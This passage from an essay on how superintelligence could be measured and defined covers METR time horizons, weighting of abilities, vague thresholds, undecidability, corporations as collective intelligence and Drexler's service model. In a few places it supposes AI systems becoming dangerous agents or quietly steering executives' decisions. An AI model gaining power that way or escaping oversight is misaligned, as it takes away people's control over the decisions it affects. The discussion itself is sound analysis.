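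METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it meant going back to comparisons with other systems when the difficulty scale failed. Results on other tests also depend on the conditions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, depending on the software around it.

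Adding longer tasks can extend METR's scale only as long as people can supply times for them. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human timing, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. Estimates are less reliable than measured times, and a task that no human can do has no human completion time to estimate.

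Checking the results also becomes harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are informative while people are the better judges. If a system had better judgement than METR's staff, a low grade for an evaluation it designed might mean that the evaluation was bad or that the staff failed to see why it was good.

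### A scale for tasks that no human can do

To remain meaningful above the human level, a scale needs tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. Factoring large numbers is one example. A computer can multiply two 500-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. If a system recovers them, a single multiplication confirms the answer. Mathematical proofs written in a form that a program can check line by line also qualify, as do predictions about the near future.

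We also have to assign each task a difficulty before anyone attempts it, and a step up the scale should represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere. For factoring, we could use the number of operations that the best known method requires. The scale should start with tasks that people can do, such as finding that 8,633 is 89 × 97. If the calculated difficulties predict where people and existing programs fail, we have some reason to trust them for harder tasks, though the pattern may not continue.

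The generality metric can be used to check a difficulty scale without involving people. If success doesn't fall as the supposed difficulty rises, as with the rats and the odours, either the scale is wrong or the systems are specialists. Testing several systems of different designs would help to tell which, since they are unlikely to all have the same specialism. But the check requires systems that sometimes fail, so the scale must always include tasks that even the best system fails.

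Difficulty ratings based on the best known method would still be provisional. If a mathematician found a fast way to factor large numbers, factoring tasks at the top of the scale would become easy. A system's capability score could then fall even though its record of solved problems was still valid. Someone would also have to determine how large a number must be for factoring it to be as difficult as finding a given proof. In principle, Levin's Kt measures both in the same unit, but nobody can calculate it for tasks this hard.

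Such a scale is much easier to build for one kind of task than for general capability. A test with numbers of every length up to a million digits would still measure only factoring. Designing a useful experiment or choosing a research direction is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but neither has an obvious unit of difficulty or a quick way to check the result that doesn't require good judgement.

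## Whether capability is one quantity, and where the threshold falls

Suppose testers had one good difficulty scale for factoring numbers and another for designing experiments. A system would then have two scores, and anyone who wanted to call it superintelligent would have to turn them into one verdict. This is hard because "superintelligent" is vague about both how to combine abilities and where the threshold falls. "Tall" is vague only about the threshold, since everyone agrees on how to measure height, so a fairground can settle who is tall enough for a ride by choosing a number. "Athletic" is vague in both ways, because sprinters and gymnasts are good at different things, and people would have to agree on how to score one against the other before choosing a number would help.

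### Improving everything at once

In a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion", the economist Robin Hanson objected to treating overall ability as one thing that someone could improve directly. He imagined a person who discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself, until he outdoes the rest of the world. Nobody expects this, because "better" covers health, jokes, businesses and many other things that people improve in different ways. Hanson saw a similar flaw in predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. If intelligence is only an average of abilities at many mental tasks, the average can't rise unless some of those abilities do.

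Robin Hanson is willing to add capacities together to describe history. The post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reproduces his reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who feared that machines far more capable than people might destroy what people value. Hanson wrote that our total power and capacity have consistently increased, and that the increase has sped up in big transitions, from primates to humans to farmers to industry. He thought the worry depended on our descendants having more capacity and different values, and it mattered little to him whether that capacity came from intelligence or raw physical power.

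This is consistent with his earlier complaint. National income also combines very different things, such as wheat and surgery, and is useful for comparing centuries. But a country can raise it only by raising the output of particular sectors, such as farms or hospitals.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the "linear model", the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially depend on this model, because an exponential curve needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

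Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can be very good at one kind of goal and hopeless at another, and there is no definitive way to divide goals and environments into types or weight each type. A formula could still give a system a single score, such as 3.56, perhaps with a penalty for incompetence at important tasks. But they argue that someone else could always produce a formula that was about as plausible and gave a very different score.

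Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody has made them the standard. People would achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or in midair, and they can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. It would be unfair for a dolphin to blame us for doing badly in its environment, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it may be just as unfair to judge an AI system outside the environment it depends on. Even among human abilities, it is unclear whether seeing objects in a cluttered room belongs in the same measure as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would ignore a large part of human cognition, and including it would require deciding how much weight to give it.

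They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities and sometimes makes mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such a mistake shows only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, though it might show that a system was far below us if intelligence were a single quantity. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test shows little about what else a system can do.

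Their argument shows that no single weighting is correct, but different weightings could still usually agree. If the same systems did well at nearly everything, almost any weighting would rank them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses a great deal of information only to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak, so much of the dispute is about how strong those correlations are.

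### The analogy with strength

Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) defends "intelligence" by comparing it with strength. Calling the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. "Stronger" is a convenient summary of these claims, and people can use the word without believing in a pure essence of strength. Alexander's argument also applies to the later case against the linear model.

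A summary term like "strength" stops working for people who are closer in ability. If Tyson would win at boxing but Arnold Schwarzenegger can lift more, it would be a mistake to insist that one of them is objectively stronger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. Scott Alexander also says that "strength" would be a worthless concept if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights.

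He argues that intelligence passes this test. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as grip strength in a person's two hands, which correlates at 0.76. Humans also do better than chimpanzees and cows on both parts, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-2.

A correlation of 0.72 still leaves many exceptions. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with the better verbal score also has the better mathematical score about 76% of the time. In the other 24%, who ranks higher overall depends on how much weight each score gets. Scott Alexander's example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who scored 135 on an IQ test. That is very high for someone selected only for chess, but probably lower than the scores of some professors at a local university.

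The post also contains an answer to Hanson. Larger neural networks with more training data tend to do better at a wide variety of tasks, even though nobody programs each improvement separately, so increasing size and data might improve many abilities at once. An intelligence explosion would then need no theory of betterness. Scott Alexander compares it to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, and the steroids make that person stronger. He claims only that such an explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

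The correlations he cites come from people, animals and successive versions of one kind of program. People share a body plan, and GPT-2 and GPT-4 share a basic design and training method. There is less reason to expect the same correlations across a language model, a chess program and a person. He acknowledges that some animals are exceptions, such as birds with specialized navigation instincts, and that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. The analogy therefore works best for comparing systems that have similar designs or are very far apart in capability.

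### Ranking systems without weights

A small example shows how far one can get without agreeing on weights. Three systems have scores from 0 to 10 for three abilities.

| System | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Average with equal weights | Average with the first counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5.67 | 6.50 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| Z | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.33 | 9.50 |

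Y is ahead of X when all three abilities count equally, and X is ahead of Y when the first counts double. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the first two abilities, X leads exactly when

4w₁ > 5w₂

because X is 4 points better at the first ability and 5 points worse at the second. The third makes no difference, since both systems score 5. So X leads if the first ability counts more than 1.25 times as much as the second, and nothing about X or Y can tell us whether it should.

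The formula for combining scores matters as well as the weights. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten scores, including planning, memory and generality, using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. This penalizes uneven systems. If the first ability counts one and a half times as much as each of the others, an ordinary average puts X ahead of Y by 6.1 to 5.9, while a geometric mean puts Y ahead by 5.7 to 5.6.

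Chojecki's index also becomes zero if any score with a positive weight is zero. One of the ten scores is for self-revision, the improvements a system makes to itself without human labels. An office script and a capable AI assistant would both have an index of zero if neither revised itself. By default, self-revision has one and a half times the weight of planning, and physical embodiment has half the weight of planning. For software without a body, Chojecki says he divides embodiment's half-point of weight equally among planning, memory and tool use, but he adds a quarter-point to each. This error is minor, but no measurement could show which weights are right.

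Z avoids these problems because it does better than X and Y at every ability, so it has a higher average under any positive weights and a higher geometric mean. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. Dominance doesn't require meaningful units. Squaring every score for the first ability would greatly favour X over Y in an ordinary average, but it wouldn't change which systems dominate which.

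The drawback is that dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including X and Y. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two random systems dominated the other would be 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Correlation helps a great deal. If every ability correlates at 0.5 with every other, and scores follow a bell curve, the chance for n abilities is

2 / (n + 1)

which is a half for three abilities and about 18% for ten. Scott Alexander's correlations therefore make dominance far more common than it would be by chance, and yet most pairs remain unranked on a list of ten abilities.

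Longer lists of tasks make agents harder to rank. Once X leads at one task and Y at another, no additional task can make either dominate. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Similarly, neither the Sun nor humanity dominates the other on any list that includes both lighting up asteroids and multiplying numbers. Changing the weights doesn't affect dominance, but dividing tasks more finely can eliminate it. For example, Z's score of 9 for the second ability might be an average that includes one narrow task at which Y does better.

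A compromise is to agree on a range of reasonable weights and rank two systems only when every weighting in the range gives the same order. Suppose X raises its score for the second ability from 3 to 7. It still doesn't dominate Y, which has 8, but it now leads unless the second ability counts at least four times as much as the first. Anyone who considers such a weighting unreasonable can therefore rank X higher. This answers part of the objection about rival formulas. Even if only some of them put a system's intelligence at 3.56, all of them may rank it above another system. Someone has to choose the range, but people who disagree about exact weights may find a range easier to accept.

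### Where the line falls

Even if we agreed on how to combine abilities into one score, we would still have to decide how high the score must be. Bostrom's definition uses the phrases "greatly exceeds" and "virtually all", neither of which has a sharp boundary. A system that is far ahead of people in all of 1,000 domains would still lead in virtually all of them if it lost its lead in one. If losing one lead never makes the difference, we can repeat the step 1,000 times and conclude that a system with no leads at all is ahead in virtually all domains. This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the same reasoning seems to show that one grain of sand is a heap. The same argument applies to "greatly exceeds" if we reduce the system's margin a little at a time.

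The word "humans" has a different problem, because it can refer to several separate standards rather than neighbouring points on a scale. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, similarly says of "human-level" AI that people differ too much in their ability to do any particular kind of cognitive work for there to be a single human level. A definition can settle this by naming a group, but "a large team of experts" brings back the problem of the heap, since removing one expert never turns a large team into a small one.

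The standard for machines has also moved over time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people treated as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. The standard moved because people changed their minds about which tasks mattered, not because its boundaries were unclear. A definition that relies on "domains of interest" changes with those judgments.

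Supervaluationism, a philosophical approach to vague boundaries, accepts a statement as true if it is true wherever one could reasonably draw the line. Suppose reasonable readings of "virtually all" run from 90% to 99% of domains, and those of "greatly" run from twice as good to ten times as good, where such ratios make sense. A system that is 20 times as good as people in 995 of 1,000 domains is superintelligent on every reading, while one that leads in only 800 doesn't qualify on any. A system that is five times as good in 950 domains is a borderline case. The ends of the 90% to 99% range are also vague, but this doesn't matter for systems far outside it.

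AI systems may spend a long time in the borderline region or never leave it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI that is superhuman at many things and poor at others is much more likely than AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. An uneven system might fail the definition because of a few dozen unusual domains, even if it designed computers far better than any engineer. Good's argument about machines that design better machines would still apply to it. In judging whether that argument applies, a system's score at machine design is more informative than whether it is superintelligent.

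### Attempts to state a threshold

Public statements have mostly defined superintelligence in phrases that are still vague. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "Significantly" and "essentially all" are vague in the same way as Bostrom's words, though "all humans" rules out a comparison with the average person.

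Aguirre distinguishes several levels:

- Human-competitive AI performs tasks at an average human level and sometimes better.
- Expert-competitive AI performs most tasks as well as a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy.
- Full AGI can do roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own, at or above expert level, and can learn new ones efficiently.
- Superintelligence far surpasses human abilities across all domains and outperforms collective human expertise.

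What Aguirre calls full AGI is beyond any one person, and he compares it to the combined intelligence of a large collection of top experts. This is a much higher threshold than in definitions that require only matching a person at most tasks, so two people could agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence, as he defines it, may involve greater generality, quality, speed or something else, so a system might qualify by being much faster without being any better. As a minimum, he suggests imagining many AGIs that each run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well.

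A precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing. *Keep the Future Human* mentions leaked documents that reportedly showed a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defining AGI by whether it had earned OpenAI $100 billion. Accountants can check that figure, but it depends on prices, competitors and advertising as well as on what the AI can do.

Chojecki offers the most exact definition. His scale runs from fixed automation at AAI-0 to full AGI at AAI-4 and superintelligence at AAI-5. To reach AAI-5, a system has to beat teams of human experts, or the best automated alternatives, in every family of tasks in a fixed test. For a family F, the margin is

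m(F) = (average quality of the system − average quality of the experts) / standard error of the difference

and it has to reach a threshold that the examiners publish beforehand, such as 2. A further condition asks for such margins in 95% of families, which is redundant, as he acknowledges, because the rule already requires them in all.

Because the margin is the average lead divided by its standard error, a system can pass by being detectably better than the experts, while the usual definitions require it to be much better. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the system's lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks in a family, the standard error is 0.1/√25 = 0.02, so an average lead of 0.02 gives a margin of 1, and the system fails. With 100 tasks, the same lead gives a margin of 2, and it passes. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.002 is enough.

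The test can also reject systems that ought to pass. If a system's true lead is three standard errors in each of 20 separate families, chance variation will push at least one measured lead below two standard errors about 97% of the time. Examiners could add more tasks to make this less likely, but then smaller leads would pass too. They would do better to require that a lead be both statistically reliable and above a minimum size, which they would have to choose.

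The other conditions for AAI-5 concern more than capability. The system's rate of self-improvement must not be falling in at least 80% of families and may fall only slightly in the rest. The system also needs high scores for coordination, accurate predictions and completing work cheaply, and it has to keep integrating new tools. A system that answered every question better than any team of experts, but had stopped improving, would not qualify. Several scores are capped at 1, and examiners may set that maximum at the level of an expert team. A system far above the experts would then get the same score as one that equals them.

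Chojecki proves that a system at AAI-3, or "baby AGI", must reach AAI-5 with finite resources. For the proof, Chojecki assumes that each of the ten scores keeps rising at some minimum rate until it reaches its threshold, and that the margins over the experts do the same. Anything that keeps rising at a minimum rate will reach any fixed level, so most of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. They also amount to the across-the-board improvement that Hanson doubted.

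On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document that asks companies developing and deploying "frontier models" to adopt internal controls, outside auditing and board oversight. The article mentions no definition of super intelligence. The commitments it describes apply to frontier models, so a company could follow them without knowing whether its system was superintelligent.

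An executive order issued the same day requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, the order can't change the legal definition of AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so agencies could now refer to a spam filter as super intelligence in official correspondence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order also requires a proposal for a federal definition within 60 days, by late November 2026. The president's science adviser must say whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and only Congress can enact it.

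| Source | Compared with | Range of tasks | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Keep the Future Human | Collective human expertise | All domains | Far |
| Chojecki | Expert teams or the best automated alternatives | Every family in a fixed test | About two standard errors |
| US executive order | Nothing | Anything that agencies called AI | No requirement |

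### Whether a procedure could decide from the program

Even a precise definition might not let us recognize superintelligence by examining a program. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that no general procedure can determine whether a machine is intelligent, so people might not know when superintelligent machines had arrived. They relied on Rice's theorem, which applies to properties that depend only on the output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

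Applied to superintelligence, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a checker could examine any program and determine whether it was superintelligent.
2. Let S be a superintelligent program, and let P be any program at all.
3. Write a new program Q that runs P until it stops, discards the result and then answers questions exactly as S would.
4. If P eventually stops, Q gives all of S's answers. If P runs forever, Q never answers anything.
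5. The checker's verdict on Q therefore tells us whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem. The argument from that theorem counts Q as superintelligent even if P takes a trillion years to stop. Fox thinks speed is part of intelligence, and says a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would seem less intelligent, however good its answers. Two programs can give the same answers at very different speeds, so on his view intelligence doesn't depend only on what a program computes, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Some properties that depend on more than what a program computes are easy to decide, such as whether it has exactly 12 internal states. Fox concludes that, without a more complete and formal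 definition of intelligence, nobody has proved whether a general checker is possible.

He is right that Rice's theorem doesn't settle the question, but a time limit alone doesn't seem to make the checker possible. Suppose Q runs P for only as many steps as the question has symbols, then answers at random if P has stopped and as S would otherwise. Q is now only slightly slower than S. If P never stops, Q always gives S's answers, but if P stops after a million steps, Q answers every question longer than a million symbols at random. A checker that required good answers to questions of every length, within a time limit slightly longer than S needs, would again let us determine whether P stops.

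The result matters little in practice, because nobody needs good answers to questions of unlimited length. If questions have at most 1,000 bits and the program has a fixed time to answer, one could in principle run it on all of them. No theorem about computation prevents this, but the method is useless because there would be roughly 10³⁰¹ questions to run and answers to mark. The argument also rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Programmers prove that particular programs will stop, although no method can do this for all programs, and testers can gather good evidence about a system without proving anything.

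A property can be undecidable without being vague. Whether a program eventually stops is a precise question, even when we have no way to answer it. Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program always prints zero, so the undecidability it establishes is not specific to superintelligence.

### When a vague term is still usable

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that a vague but familiar term makes people think they agree about a goal when they don't. It also makes bad science easier, because researchers who haven't specified what they are testing can interpret almost any result as support. They think that disagreements over "AGI" and "superintelligence" partly reflect different views about what society should want, and that the technical language of formal proposals such as Legg and Hutter's obscures those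 choices. They would replace AGI as the main goal of AI research with several more specific goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object mainly to using a vague term as a research goal or in a claim that an experiment is supposed to confirm. They don't think every contested concept is useless. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness are, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the view that such disagreement helps the idea of privacy adapt to new technology. Aguirre accepts that his own terms are reductive, but he uses them for a different purpose, because he thinks people need names for the levels at which AI would start to affect society in new ways.

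Both positions are reasonable, because how precise a term needs to be depends on its use. People can agree that a pocket calculator isn't superintelligent, and they can discuss what would happen if a system far outperformed every team of experts at every task, since any sensible weighting and threshold would count it as superintelligent. The term is much less useful for comparing two leading AI models, because which one is closer to superintelligence may depend on weights that nobody has justified.

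Laws and contracts need more precision, because people will argue about the borderline cases. A ban on superintelligence would be especially hard to apply, since it would have to stop a project before there was a finished system to test. Regulators would probably need a substitute they could measure earlier, such as the computing power a company uses for training or a model's results on a few dangerous tasks. The substitute wouldn't have to match the meaning of "superintelligence" exactly. People can drive dangerously below the speed limit, but the limit is still useful because drivers can tell whether they are obeying it.

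## Which system the capability belongs to

A law that restricts AI models by their test results has to specify what takes the test. The same model may fail a task on its own but pass it with a calculator, a search engine or a second program that checks its work. The same question applies on a larger scale to firms and markets, which do things that none of their members can do alone.

### Markets and corporations

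Some people argue that superintelligence already exists in the form of markets. They measure intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services:

1. A market is a collection of people and firms that trade with one another in their own interest.
2. People who trade produce far more than the same people would if nothing organized them.
3. Whatever produces far more than unorganized people is more intelligent than they are, and therefore superintelligent.
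4. Therefore markets are superintelligent.

The usual example is a pencil. Different people cut the wood, mine the graphite and make the rubber, and probably none of them could make a pencil from scratch. The ability to make pencils belongs to the market rather than to anyone in it, and we can measure that ability by counting pencils, without attributing goals to the market.

But output is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends heavily on the producers' resources. A drought reduces the harvest without making farmers less clever, and a country with ten times as many people produces about ten times as much by the same methods. The third step also sets a lower threshold than Bostrom does, since he requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains. A market that is excellent at supplying pencils may be no better than its best member at proving theorems.

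Corporations have managers and plans, so they look more like agents than markets do. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* compares corporations with fictional AIs that pursue badly chosen goals. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later made a similar comparison for capitalism. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimizers, like evolution. But belonging to the same category doesn't make them equally capable, because an optimizer can pursue a goal relentlessly and still be bad at achieving it.

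*The other superintelligence* goes further, arguing that no reasonable definition of "intelligent agent" excludes human groups, and that groups have more intelligence, agency and goal-seeking behaviour than individuals. Groups may know more than individuals, but their preferences can be less consistent. A committee whose members each have consistent preferences can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, like the environments in Alexander's election.

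*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations are intelligent, and reports Luke Muehlhauser's objection that they are less versatile than people. A rocket company designs better rockets than any engineer could alone, but that doesn't mean it could write a better novel than the best human novelist.

### Work that can be divided

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, because they do very well at tasks that managers can split into many pieces small enough for one person each, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. According to the article, ten thousand average physicists probably also could not have matched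 Einstein's invention of general relativity.

A formula known as Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers with many processors, shows how much dividing the work can help. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to be done in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 90 of those days are work that others could share. Ten people would need 19 days, a thousand would need just over 10, and no number of people could finish in less than 10.

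The Einstein example concerns quality, so the formula doesn't apply to it. If each physicist independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the theory, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of ten thousand physicists found it. If each had no chance, the group would have none. We don't know which case is closer to the truth, and the group would also have to recognize the right theory among thousands of wrong ones.

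A commenter on the article replied that an organization's structure might produce more than parallel work does, because many minds could interact in a way that imitates a greater mind. Checking a proof is a modest example. If one reader catches 90% of the errors, three readers who make independent mistakes together miss only 0.1%. Each reads the whole proof, so the improvement doesn't come from dividing the work.

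How much a group gains depends on how well its members can share what they know. By rough estimates, fifteen cats have as many connections between neurons as one person. But fifteen cats trading treats couldn't learn algebra, because a trade conveys very little of what each cat knows. AI programs might exchange information much more fully than people or cats can, so the limits of today's corporations are weak evidence about what a collection of such programs could do. AISafety.info likewise expects that future AI systems could combine great numbers with speed and exceptional thinking.

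### General capability as a collection of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes how AI could become superintelligent without any unified agent, a result Drexler calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation program takes in a text, returns another and stops. Extensive knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry might improve its translations, but the program would not need to pursue any plan in the world.

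A fixed list of services would fail at the first task nobody had anticipated, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. When someone makes a request, some programs interpret it and ask for clarification, others suggest designs, and others build, test and monitor the new service. Some services develop better AI methods, so the whole collection can improve quickly even though no program rewrites itself. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in AGI. The technology that provides these services can produce agents without being an agent itself.

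Drexler also thinks that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse learning with competence. A perfectly general learning program can acquire any skill but may not have acquired a particular one, and a translation program can be excellent without learning anything while people use it. Learning and competence can even belong to different systems. For example, a self-driving car company can have a development system that learns from the experience of all its cars, millions of miles a day, and trains the program that each car uses to drive.

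Any measure of such a collection therefore needs a deadline. Suppose there are 100 tasks, services already exist for 60 of them, and the development services can supply another 30 within a week. The collection scores 60% if it has to respond immediately and 90% if it has a week. We can calculate both scores without deciding whether the collection as a whole wants anything.

One objection is that someone could assemble the services into an agent. Services for planning, predicting how people will react and writing programs would be very useful parts for one. Drexler accepts that his services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. He also says that the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour need further study.

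His main answer is that he expects people to have remarkably little incentive to build an agent with open-ended goals that transforms itself, because the services could already do anything it could do for them, including developing new services, and would be easier to build and more stable. He adds that services could help constrain such agents if they appeared, and that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent.

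This answer is stronger as a point about definitions than as a prediction. Drexler shows that wide-ranging capability doesn't require a single agent, and the possibility of assembling one doesn't refute that. But a small average incentive to assemble one doesn't mean nobody will. Some customers may prefer to state a goal once and leave the rest to a program, because supervising dozens of services takes work.

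### Intelligence as the process that forms agents

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) ask how identifiable systems, such as corporations, markets and Drexler's services, come to exist. They object that Legg and Hutter's definition starts with an agent that is already separate from its environment and already has a goal, and so leaves out the process that produced the separation and the goal. They regard that process as a more general kind of intelligence, and problem-solving agents as its products.

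Weinbaum and Veitas use evolution as their main example. A frog is very good at catching flies, but the problem of catching flies with a tongue didn't exist until something like a frog did. Evolution produced the problem and the solution together. They call this kind of formation individuation, a term they take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon.

Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of two people who disagree but have to act jointly. Each point the two settle limits what they can sensibly propose next, and they may end up as a partnership with positions of its own. Remaining disagreements can still change the partnership or break it up. Nobody stated the problem in advance, and neither person planned the result. Weinbaum and Veitas think something similar happens at many levels, and that what forms at one level becomes part of something at the next.

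Most of this is too abstract to measure, but they do propose one quantity, information integration, which they adapt from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. It compares how strongly the parts of a group affect one another with how strongly they are connected to everything else. A simple version uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

integration = sum of the parts' separate entropies − entropy of the group as a whole

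We then divide the group's integration by the information that the group shares with its surroundings. Suppose four lamps flash at random, each on half the time. Lamps 1 and 2 always match, lamps 3 and 4 always match, and the two pairs agree 89% of the time. Lamps 1 and 2 have one bit of entropy each but only one bit together, so their integration is 1 bit. They share about half a bit with the other pair, so their ratio is about 2. Lamps 1 and 3 have an integration of about half a bit and share about 1.5 bits with the other two, so their ratio is about a third. We therefore group lamp 1 with lamp 2.

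The ratio could help to find where a system ends, for which Biehl found no accepted formal method. But it doesn't measure capability, and some capabilities lower it. A good weather forecaster has a lower ratio because it shares a great deal of information with the weather, while a sealed box of gears that only turn one another has a high one. Weinbaum and Veitas say that a boundary requires integration, and that individuation also requires interactions that reinforce themselves. They accept that stars and rivers have some intelligence in their sense, though in most cases a limited amount. Their definition is too broad to define superintelligence, but it is a useful reminder that a test gives a system a problem that somebody else has already found and stated.

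### Whether the "super" is in the equipment

A different objection is that there may never be any superintelligence, only ordinary intelligence with better equipment. When people explain why AI could far surpass us, they usually mention faster processors, larger memories, and copies that share what they learn. On this view, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person is still doing what people do, just as a crane does the same lifting as a person but with more power. We should therefore call such an AI "super-equipped".

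Speed and quality are different, as the argument says, which is why Bostrom gave them separate names. But equipment can change which problems a system can solve as well as how quickly it solves them. For example, a machine with only 100 internal states can't always check whether every opening bracket in a line has a matching closing one. However fast it runs, it loses count when too many brackets are open at once. With unlimited paper to write on, it can solve the problem for lines of any length by following a very simple rule.

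Capability also depends on methods. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, but someone with the same equipment who notices that they form 500 pairs, each adding up to 1,001, needs only one multiplication. A program that discovered thousands of such shortcuts would gain capability that faster processors don't provide.

A defender might reply that people could still understand any such discovery, because an expert can explain anything to someone who has enough time. This may be true in principle, but no one lives long enough to read a proof that takes 10,000 years to read. A computer could still check each line, so we could know that the proof was correct without understanding it.

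Separating intelligence from equipment is also harder for an AI than for a person. We can test a mathematician without a computer, but a program can't run without one. Some equipment therefore has to count as part of the system, and the argument gives no way to decide how much. To measure capability, it is enough to state how much equipment was included.

### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, also emphasizes equipment but draws a different conclusion. It argues that discussions of AI should focus on power, defined as the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than people in ancient times, although their brains are much the same, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, comparable to electricity or the internet.

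Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability need not give an AI system greater power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who worry about superintelligence think power follows almost inevitably from capability, so they concentrate on keeping control of very powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on institutions, incentives and regulation to stop capable systems from becoming powerful.

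*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* responds to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI advisers. The post expresses doubt that anything capable of this would be "normal technology". It also suggests a problem for the distinction between capability and power. A program that only gives advice has no formal power, and the executive can ignore it. But if she never does, the program's advice determines what the company does, and it would be misleading to attribute those decisions to her alone. To find out whether she or the program has the power, we would need to know what she does when the advice is bad.

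*AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start to AI's effects would not imply that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the essay's larger thesis, but one can accept it and still distinguish intelligence from power.

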